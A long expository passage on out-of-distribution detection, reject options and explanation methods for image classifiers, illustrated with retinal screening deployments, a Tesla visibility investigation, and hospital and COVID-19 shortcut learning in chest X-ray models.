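This defence answers only part of the criticism. A classifier without a class for dogs is wrong about every dog, so an error monitor has to flag every dog, just as a detector of foreign images does. The dogs that passed as trucks are failures by either standard. The two standards differ for known classes. An error monitor may reasonably flag the photograph of the keyboard and mouse, since the classifier might choose the object that isn't on the official label. It doesn't need to flag a cartoon cat that the classifier recognises, although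 the cartoon is foreign to a training set of photographs.

Krumpl and colleagues measured how well 21 detectors do these two jobs, and the table shows AUROCs for three of them. The second measures the distance to nearby training images in the feature space, and the third, GRAM, uses statistics from early and late layers of the network.

| Score | Right from wrong answers on familiar images | Correctly classified familiar images from new classes | Misclassified familiar images from new classes |
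|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The maximum softmax probability is a good general signal of which answers not to trust, but it often fails to distinguish a hard image of a known class from an image of a new one. GRAM separates these much better but doesn't indicate whether an answer about an image of a known class is right. The softmax score may be enough for an operator who would discard both kinds of image, but one who wants to send new classes to one team and hard images of known classes to another would do better with both methods.

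Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detectors and likewise found that those using simple probability scores were best at catching wrong answers on familiar images. For images of new classes, the best detector depended on the network and on how much the images differed from familiar ones. They tried to predict the best detectors for a network from eight measurements of its features, without using any images of new classes. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, the predicted shortlist contained a detector whose average shortfall from the best available was 55% to 80% smaller than that of any single fixed choice. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same length. A developer with an unusual network still has to test detectors on the kinds of image it might receive.

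### A strange 5 and an unfamiliar 8

An alarm without an explanation warns the user not to rely on the answer, but the user still can't tell whether the image shows a new class or an odd example of a known one. A person may be able to pick the right class for an odd example from the classifier's list, but a new class has to be added to the list.

Stoica and colleagues built a detector whose score comes from counterfactuals, so that the same calculation can help explain the alarm. For each class other than the predicted one, the detector finds a nearby point in the feature space that belongs to that class. It then averages the distances to these points:

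s(x) = (1 / (C − 1)) Σ ‖CF(z, y) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

Here z stands for the image's features, CF(z, y) for the counterfactual in class y, C for the number of classes and μ for the average features of the training set. The sum runs over every class except the predicted one. A low score means a small change would alter the predicted class, which the researchers expect more often with images from classes the model was not trained on. In the simplest version, each counterfactual is the nearest training image in class y. With 100 classes, computing the score took about 9 milliseconds per image.

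For their main example of an explanation, the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and treated 6 to 9 as new. For each image, the explanation shows the closest training images from the predicted class, then the closest from each of the other classes. In one case, the network read an 8 as a 3. The nearest 3s looked different from the 8, which was closer to the 2s in the feature space, but those didn't match either. A user who finds no good match in any class can conclude that the symbol is new. In the other case, the network read an oddly written 5 as a 0. The nearest 0s didn't resemble it, but the closest images from the other classes were 5s that did. The user can then correct the answer, and a developer can add more 5s like it to the training set.

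The distances alone don't separate these cases, because in both the input was closer to another class than to the predicted one. A program that switched to the nearest class would correctly change the 0 to a 5, but would also wrongly change the 3 to a 2. The user tells the cases apart by comparing the pictures. Someone who already knows what an 8 looks like hardly needs this help. The method would be more valuable for people who can compare images but can't name what they show, like novice birdwatchers. Stoica and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so their suggestion that the explanations reduce over-reliance on the classifier is untested.

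An explanation shown only after an alarm also can't help when the detector misses the image. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar digits, the detector accepted 44% of the new digits. A system could show the nearest examples with every answer, but users would then have to inspect many explanations of correct answers.

### Explaining the detector rather than the classifier

In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022) give reasons to doubt that existing explanations of a classifier also explain why a detector flags an image as unfamiliar. They point out that attributions may look much the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. They instead use concepts, which are directions in the feature space that correspond to something a person might recognise, such as stripes. An image's score for a concept measures how strongly its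 features point in that direction.

To test whether a set of concepts captures what a detector does, the researchers reconstruct the features from the concept scores alone and run the detector again. They call the result detection completeness:

completeness = (AUROC with concepts only − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81, for example, completeness is 0.31 / 0.40, or about 0.78. For a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, concepts chosen to explain only the classifier preserved almost all of its accuracy, with a completeness of 0.977 on the equivalent measure. The same concepts had a completeness of 0.774 for a detector based on maximum softmax probability. This rose to 0.960 when Choi and colleagues took the detector into account in choosing the concepts. An explanation can therefore be accurate about why the network classified a picture as a dolphin but leave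 out much of why the detector accepted the picture.

The explanation compares an image's concept scores with the average for familiar images of the predicted class. For images that the classifier called dolphins, the two most important concepts were dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. The researchers consider both intuitive, but the sea is background. If the detector relies on it, it might wrongly flag a dolphin in an indoor pool as unfamiliar and miss an unfamiliar animal in the waves. The explanation is useful here because it reveals a possible shortcut in the detector.

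In another example, the detector accepted a scene from outside the training classes that the classifier had labelled a collie. The explanation showed a high score for furry dog skin, which the picture did contain, so the mistake was understandable. In a further example, the classifier labelled a horse a collie and the detector flagged it. The benchmark counts this as a false alarm because horses were one of the 50 known classes, but the warning was useful because the classifier was wrong. Like the strange 5, the horse was an odd example of a known class, with unusual scores on concepts typical of horses, such as a round brown body. Choi and colleagues suggest adding horses with other colouring to the training set.

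Their method needs a collection of foreign images to learn the concepts. They did not test the explanations on users, and they argue that such a study would be harder than one about a classifier. People can often guess which features should identify a collie, but they can't learn from a few examples how varied the familiar collies are.

Another approach uses the same check to raise an alarm and to help explain it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* starts from European aviation guidance that calls for monitoring the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. Its check on the internal representation looks for the features behind a prediction, so it could also show an engineer which features were missing. A check like this probably wouldn't have caught the dogs in the experiment with cats, because their features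 were nearly the same as the cats'.

### Naming the kind of shift

Jaziri and colleagues proved that a single score can't reliably distinguish between kinds of foreign data, and they offer a method that uses many scores. They train a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, on the familiar images. For each new image, the method adds noise at several levels, uses the model to remove it, and compares the results with the original on individual pixels, overall structure, texture and other properties. A small network learns to identify the kind of shift from the resulting scores.

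With ten everyday classes as the familiar data, the method identified the kind correctly 71% of the time. The best single detector reached 53%, but a network given all the ordinary detectors' scores also reached 71%, so most of the improvement came from using several scores and the diffusion model added little. The diffusion model made a much larger difference with ImageNet as the familiar data, where the method reached 62% and the combined detectors 34%. The ImageNet test included difficult photographs of known classes, photographs of new classes and artificially corrupted photographs, so it covered the distinction between the strange 5 and the unfamiliar 8. The method is slower than an ordinary detector because the diffusion model must process each image at several noise levels.

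The small network learned from labelled examples of each kind of shift, so it too can only choose from a fixed list. If a camera developed a fault that wasn't among the examples, the network would have to label it as one of the kinds on the list. Without labels, the researchers could only sort the images into a number of groups chosen in advance. The groups matched the true kinds about half the time, and a person would still have to look at each group to find out what its images had in common.

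## Eye screening in Thai clinics: images too poor to judge

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' retinas at check-ups and send the photos to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses typically emailed several weeks of normal-looking images in one batch, then waited another week or two for the results.

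Google Health built a deep learning system to grade the photographs on the spot. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, the system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Over eight months, Beede and her colleagues visited 11 clinics to watch nurses use it and interview them.

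The system had learned from high-quality scans, and its developers designed it to reject photographs below a quality threshold. Nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The share of patients affected may have been higher or lower, depending on retakes and on how often both of a patient's eyes failed. Like the blurred bird in the NIST report, the rejected images contained too little information to judge, at least by the system's standard.

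The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing images. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers responded by ending automatic referral and having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records.

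### When declining is worth its cost

Selective prediction lets a system decline to answer when its expected error rate is too high. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, call this mechanism a reject option. Chow's rule is the standard way to set the threshold for declining.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is at least as good as declining when 1 − p ≤ c, or

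p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.2 and a loss of 1 for each error, the system should answer only when its best answer is at least 80% likely to be correct. If the best answer is only 70% likely to be correct, the average loss is 0.3 for answering and 0.2 for declining, so the system should decline.

The value of c depends more on the clinic than on the photograph. If a remote specialist can look at the picture the same day, c might be 0.2. If the patient loses a day's pay and has to travel to a hospital, it might be 0.4. The threshold then falls to 60%, and the system should give the 70% answer it would otherwise have withheld. A threshold that works well in one clinic can be far too strict in another. The change to the Thai study's rules reduced the burden of each refusal on the patient without changing the system's grades. This form of the rule also treats all errors alike. Missing advanced disease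 is much worse than making an unnecessary referral, so a screening programme needs a separate penalty for each.

### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule gives the best decision only if p really is the probability of being right, and good calibration on average doesn't ensure this. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 90% to its best answer on each of 1,000 photographs and is right on 900 of them, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is right on 840 of the 900 sharp photographs and only 60 of the 100 blurred ones. With c = 0.2, the system answers every time under the rule, because 90% is above the 80% threshold. Its errors on the blurred photographs then add up to a loss of 40, while declining them would have meant a loss of only 20.

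Early signs of retinopathy are small, so blur can hide them and make a diseased retina look healthy in a photograph. The system may then report "no disease" with high confidence. One remedy is to check image quality separately before grading the disease, as later versions of Google's system do.

A sharp photograph can also leave the system uncertain. If the damage lies on the boundary between mild and moderate retinopathy, the best answer may again have a probability of 70%, and Chow's rule would treat the picture like a blurred one. Retaking it would leave the same uncertainty. The patient needs a second grader, an earlier follow-up or a different test. A cross-sectional scan, for example, shows swelling at the centre of the retina better than any photograph does.

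Doubt about a borderline case also matters less when both answers lead to the same action. In an Indian study, Google's system graded only four cases of severe disease too low. It called all four moderate and still referred the patients.

### Ungradable for whom?

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's grades with those of US ophthalmologists on 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system rejected 947 photographs (20.9%) as ungradable, close to the Thai figure, while the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%). At least 351 of the photographs the system rejected, more than a third, therefore contained enough information for specialists to grade. The developers had set a strict threshold so that the model grading the disease would receive better images.

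The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people, possibly because older people more often have cataracts and pupils that don't open fully. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye without drops. If all three photographs failed, they used drops to widen the pupil.

Specialists don't always agree on which images are gradable either. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, a Kenyan study, one grader called 105 images ungradable, but two others both graded 30 of them. The gap between systems and specialists can still be large. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, cites one study in which the AI rated 36% of images ungradable and the ophthalmologist 16%. Elsewhere in the review,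 the share of ungradable images ranged from 3% to 24%.

Some systems have the opposite fault and grade images they should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a test of one at a health centre in Moga, India, where human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The system flagged only four of these and graded the rest, although 21 of the 50 had cataracts. A clinic using it would have had few complaints about refusals, but some patients would have received grades based on images that human graders considered ungradable.

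A much larger English comparison suggests this is common. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits. They counted "not assessable" as a positive result, which would send the images to a human grader. Their published rates imply that one system flagged over 90% of the visits that humans called ungradable in their final grading, while another flagged just over a third and passed the rest as free of disease.

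Published accuracy figures often hide both faults. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review, cites a count of nearly 31 studies that left ungradable images out of their results. If a system grades 80 of 100 patients and gets 76 right, its published accuracy can be 95%, even though 24 patients did not get a correct grade.

Leaving these patients out is risky because some of them have the disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% again had ungradable images. Some of the disease may have developed between the two visits, but a programme still can't assume that an eye is healthy when its image is ungradable.

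Refusals may be less of a burden in well-equipped clinics. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports a deployment in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and only 1.56% needed drops to widen the pupil. Google's system has provided over a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia (Hassidim and Chou, 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up*), so even a small change in its refusal rate would affect thousands of people.

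### What a refusal should say

A nurse who reads "low confidence" doesn't know whether to take another picture, call a specialist or send the patient home. "Retake the photograph in a darker room" is an instruction she can follow, and it is often good advice because pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera capture more of the retina. But it is the wrong advice for a patient with a cataract, whose clouded lens will spoil the next photograph too. That patient needs an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light. For a borderline case, a useful message would be "clear image, signs between mild and moderate, ask a second grader".

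Like the bird classifier's replies, each of these messages is reliable only if the system has checked for that cause. A person can identify the cause when the software can't. In the English comparison, a human grader would review each unassessable image to find the reason.

Artelt and colleagues wrote in early 2022 that nobody had previously considered how to explain a system's refusal to answer. They proposed using counterfactuals, the smallest changes to the input that would have made the system answer. They worked out how to compute these efficiently for classifiers that store a few typical examples of each class and compare new inputs with them.

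With an 80% threshold, the toy program that tells cats from dogs by weight would not classify a 13.5 kg animal, because its confidence in "dog" is only 67%. A counterfactual explanation is that it would have answered "dog" if the animal had weighed about 17 kg. This is accurate, but the owner can't act on it. A counterfactual about an eye photograph is useful if it involves something the nurse can change, such as the brightness of one corner, and much less useful if it involves the width of a blood vessel. To give practical advice, a method must consider only changes that somebody could make.

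A second, related paper, *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022), extends the idea to any classifier. The method builds a simple, readable model that imitates the refusals for inputs close to the refused one, and presents either that model or a counterfactual computed from it. In tests, the counterfactuals were simple but identified fewer of the features that mattered, so a nurse might get a short instruction that fixes only part of the problem. The explanation can also be wrong about the original system because it describes the imitation.

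*Even if* (2022) proposes semifactuals, which describe a change that would have made no difference. Telling the nurse "Even if the picture had been brighter, the system would still have declined" could save a pointless retake. When the patient has a cataract, this is probably more useful than a counterfactual.

### Glare, fog and dust on the road

A driver may have only a second or two to read a reason and act on it, compared with a few minutes for a nurse. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. The investigation began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and covered about 2.4 million cars, according to the news agency Xinhua (新华社, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026).

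By July 2026 the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In all nine crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras' view. These details come from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by the US news site Electrek.

A central question is whether the car detects that its view has degraded and warns the driver in time. Tesla's software has an alert for this, but in 2024 the company changed it from red to yellow and removed the sound. NHTSA is examining that change. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres a second, so telling the driver which camera is affected and why doesn't help. A loud, early signal is better, and slowing down before the view gets too poor is better still. Handing control to the driver is a weaker safeguard than handing over to a person in the clinic, since the driver may be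 looking into the same sun or fog.

More training data can't restore what the glare has hidden, but another sensor, such as radar, could supply some of the missing information. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that using different sensors makes cars less safe because their signals can conflict. NHTSA has demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may show that the company knew of weaknesses in relying on cameras alone. Investigators have months to study such records, so a detailed account of why the system failed is useful to them, though not to the driver.

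The case has reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. It appeared to be still open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, described it as continuing.

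## Chest X-ray models that fail at another hospital

Glare, fog and blur are visible in the picture, but a model may also read sharp, well-exposed X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital less reliably than the X-rays it learned from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the NIH Clinical Center (a government research hospital), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

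The share of images labelled pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as pneumonia even if the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

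The researchers trained the same type of network on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both. They tested each network on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training images, and on patients from elsewhere. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Training images | New patients, same source | Other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
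| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The score was significantly lower in three of the five comparisons with an outside hospital. The two exceptions involve Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop there.

### How a hospital becomes a symptom

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the combined set because it could use which hospital an image came from as a clue.

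Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. In the combined test set, roughly 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If someone draws one image of each sort at random, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH is 0.92 × 0.80, or 0.736. The program ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 24.8% of pairs both images come from the same hospital, and such ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore

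0.736 + 0.248 / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested such a program and got 0.861, which is better than their network managed within either hospital.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital. One trained to do so correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal tokens that radiology staff place on patients to mark left or right differed between hospitals, but removing them would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that scanning procedures, image processing and compression could all leave identifying traces.

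To test whether pneumonia networks use the hospital an image came from as a clue, the researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The network trained with a 5% rate at both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. The network trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH had an AUROC of 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who compared the two networks on held-back images from Mount Sinai and the NIH would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana.

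This experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop between single hospitals, which could also come from differences in the patients or the labelling. But shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency images without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department used a different make of scanner, whose images the hospital stored with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only later, when they looked through the images. Similarly, an agent trained to pursue a goal can learn to seek something that merely accompanied the goal in training.

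### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained this accuracy. The developers had typically taken all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all the others from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly.

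To reproduce this, DeGrave and colleagues combined the NIH's 112,120 images, all without COVID-19, with 408 X-rays from an online collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The resulting networks averaged an AUROC of 0.992 on held-back images, but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

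The performance of networks trained on the Spanish data fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the first dataset. The Spanish data had looked safer to train on because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But the images without the disease came from one hospital and those with it from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

The researchers also considered whether a concept shift, a change in the task itself, explained the gap. Images in scientific papers usually show visible signs of COVID-19, while many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps nothing unusual in their lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Simpler networks didn't close it either.

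*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports a similar failure. One network learned to separate COVID-19 images from normal ones, and its developers tested it with normal images from a different collection. It still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 images, but it also labelled almost every normal image as COVID-19. It had apparently learned what the first collection of normal images looked like and classified everything else as COVID-19.

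### How explanations exposed the shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues used attributions to find out what their networks relied on. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image x with reference images x′, here training images without COVID-19. The score of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The derivative measures how much the output changes when pixel i changes slightly, at some point on the way from the reference image to the real one. A pixel scores high if it differs from the references and the network is sensitive to it.

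The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows left over from published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to diagnose COVID-19. The researchers then trained image generators to make COVID-negative X-rays look convincingly COVID-positive, and the reverse. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

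These results suggested a shortcut, which the researchers tested by swapping the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the image without the disease, the network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the other image, it fell from over 99.99% to 98.7%. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another pair of images, the maps had not highlighted the markers, and swapping them made no significant difference. In these cases, the maps correctly showed whether the network used the markers.

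In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. The X-ray networks in both studies are old, and their scores don't show how often current products fail at a new hospital. The risk comes from the training data, however, so a more powerful network could also learn to use the marker if it helped predict the labels in its training data.

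Researchers can improve how they test a model, whatever network it uses. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, researchers trained models on one British dataset and tested them at an independent hospital trust in Leeds and a hospital in Spain. For some of the Leeds patients, they also changed which illnesses counted as positive, to check whether other kinds of pneumonia were causing errors.

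### A bad reason for a right answer

For the apple and the blurred retina, a short warning was enough for the user. A shortcut seems to need an explanation more than either of those cases, because the X-ray looks ordinary, the network's confidence can be very high, and the fault lies in the reason for the answer. A detector could easily flag an X-ray from a new hospital, but it couldn't determine whether the diagnosis would be less accurate. It also wouldn't flag X-rays from the original hospital, where the shortcut still works.

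Testing at other hospitals doesn't always reveal a shortcut either. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled with this condition show the tube, so a network might learn to detect that instead of the collapsed lung. Because doctors elsewhere use tubes too, the network could pass tests at other hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex almost as well in the other dataset as in their own. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the external test.

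An attribution could show at a glance that the model relies on the tube, but only on an X-ray that shows one, and the untreated patient's does not. DeGrave and colleagues also had a good idea of what to look for, because they knew that the collections differed, had seen the scores drop, and could read in Zech's study that markers identify hospitals. Even so, Janizek told the Allen School that the system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many images. An engineer who has one model, good test scores and no suspicion would find such problems much harder to spot.

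### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that engineer's position by planting shortcuts in training data. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands for estimating the stage of a child's bone development. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the model had placed in other classes, and counted the model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had the signal in training. In normal models trained for comparison, less than 10% switched.

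They tested four gradient-based attribution methods. An ideal map for a model that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely the maps matched this ideal on images containing the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. A good method should score high for the shortcut model and low for the normal one.

| Method | Hands, shortcut model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, normal model |
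|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also when the model ignored it. For dogs, the simplest method matched the tag slightly better in the normal model than in the model that used it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not safely conclude that the model relied on it. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this mistake by swapping the markers and measuring the effect. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

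To imitate an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps on images without it. For three of the methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak to moderate by the researchers' rule of thumb. The maps therefore differed somewhat, a point in the methods' favour that the paper's conclusion doesn't mention. This difference would help little in practice, because the engineer has no normal model for comparison and the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

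The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept testing measures how strongly the model's answers depend on a concept, using examples the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the attributions, but only when someone thought to test for them. The scores for ordinary medical concepts did not distinguish the shortcut model from the normal one. The other method ranks training images by how much they influenced an answer. Given an image with the tag, it put more tagged training images near the top, but again the user had to know which image to try.

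In another experiment, 200 people rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to recommend each for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Among participants who weren't told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Showing similar training images also lowered the normal model's median rating to 3, so some of that caution was indiscriminate.

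Telling participants what to look for helped only those who had concept scores, who then gave the shortcut model a median rating of 2. The median stayed at 3 for those with attributions and at 4 for those without explanations. A list of possible shortcuts and a way to test for each one are thus of little use without each other.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation, and according to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" at detecting unknown shortcuts. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as detection. If explanations from two models differ measurably, they carry some information about the shortcut, but a person with only one of the models may still be unable to recognize the shortcut from its explanations.

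### Explanations in a new place

Explanations may also get worse when a model is used in unfamiliar conditions. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, tested this with about 11,000 photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations. They trained networks on photographs from three locations and tested them on those from the fourth, using each location in turn as the test.

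To measure how accurate an attribution map is, they started from a blurred copy of the photograph and restored its pixels in the map's order of importance. If the map is accurate, the model's score for the correct animal should rise quickly. With ordinary training, this measure averaged 0.778 at familiar locations and 0.584 at unfamiliar ones. It also dropped with two training methods designed for unfamiliar data, from 0.742 to 0.597 with one and from 0.612 to 0.520 with the other.

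Part of the drop may reflect the networks' own mistakes. The ordinary network identified only 46.1% of the animals at unfamiliar locations, and the measure uses the correct animal's score even when the network chose another. Partly blurred photographs are also unfamiliar inputs themselves. Maps at new locations highlighted tree branches even when the network named the animal correctly, which the researchers criticize. But if the network relied on branches, these maps were accurate and useful as a warning about the network.

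Their remedy changes the training, so that the network has similar reasons for its answers in different places. It takes two photographs of the same kind of animal, x and x′, from different locations and blends them with a random weight τ. It then compares the attribution of the blend with a blend of the two attributions:

loss = prediction error + λ · D[g(τx + (1 − τ)x′), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)] + γ · (‖g(x)‖₁ + ‖g(x′)‖₁)

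Here g is the attribution, D measures the difference between two attribution maps, and λ and γ weight the penalties. The last term keeps the maps sparse. Without it, a network could make D small by spreading the attribution evenly over every pixel, and the maps would not show which pixels mattered.

At unfamiliar locations, the method raised attribution accuracy from 0.584 to 0.644 and prediction accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. On another collection, with everyday objects, both rose by about two percentage points. The method doesn't require anyone to mark the correct reasons by hand. In one test, it increased training time from 18 to 33 minutes.

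The attributions were still much less accurate at new locations than the ordinary network's were at familiar ones. The method also needs examples of the same class from different sources, so it couldn't have helped the developers whose COVID-19 images all came from one collection. Nothing in the method discourages a shortcut that works at every training location, such as the chest tube.

### Do people notice unfamiliar cases?

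People might make up for a model's weaknesses by recognising when its reasons don't fit the case. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested people's decisions on familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing a person's profession from a biography. They trained simple models on older defendants and longer biographies, then used younger defendants and shorter biographies as the unfamiliar cases. The models' accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for defendants and 7 for biographies.

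Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help, while the others saw the model's predictions with explanations during training, and some also saw them while deciding. The static explanations coloured the features or words that counted for or against the prediction. Interactive versions also let people change a defendant's details or delete words and see how the prediction changed.

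On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and some groups did slightly better than the model in the defendant tasks, though not significantly. The explanations don't deserve credit for this, because people with no help also caught up with the model in the pretrial task. They were 7.5 percentage points behind it on familiar cases and 0.9 points ahead on unfamiliar ones. Their own accuracy fell from 60.9% to 55.9%, but the model's fell more.

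The best sign of whether people noticed a problem is how often they accepted wrong predictions. They generally did so less often on unfamiliar cases in the defendant task, but not in the biography task, even though they found that task easier to understand. Because everyone who saw predictions also saw explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations made it easier or harder for people to reject the errors.

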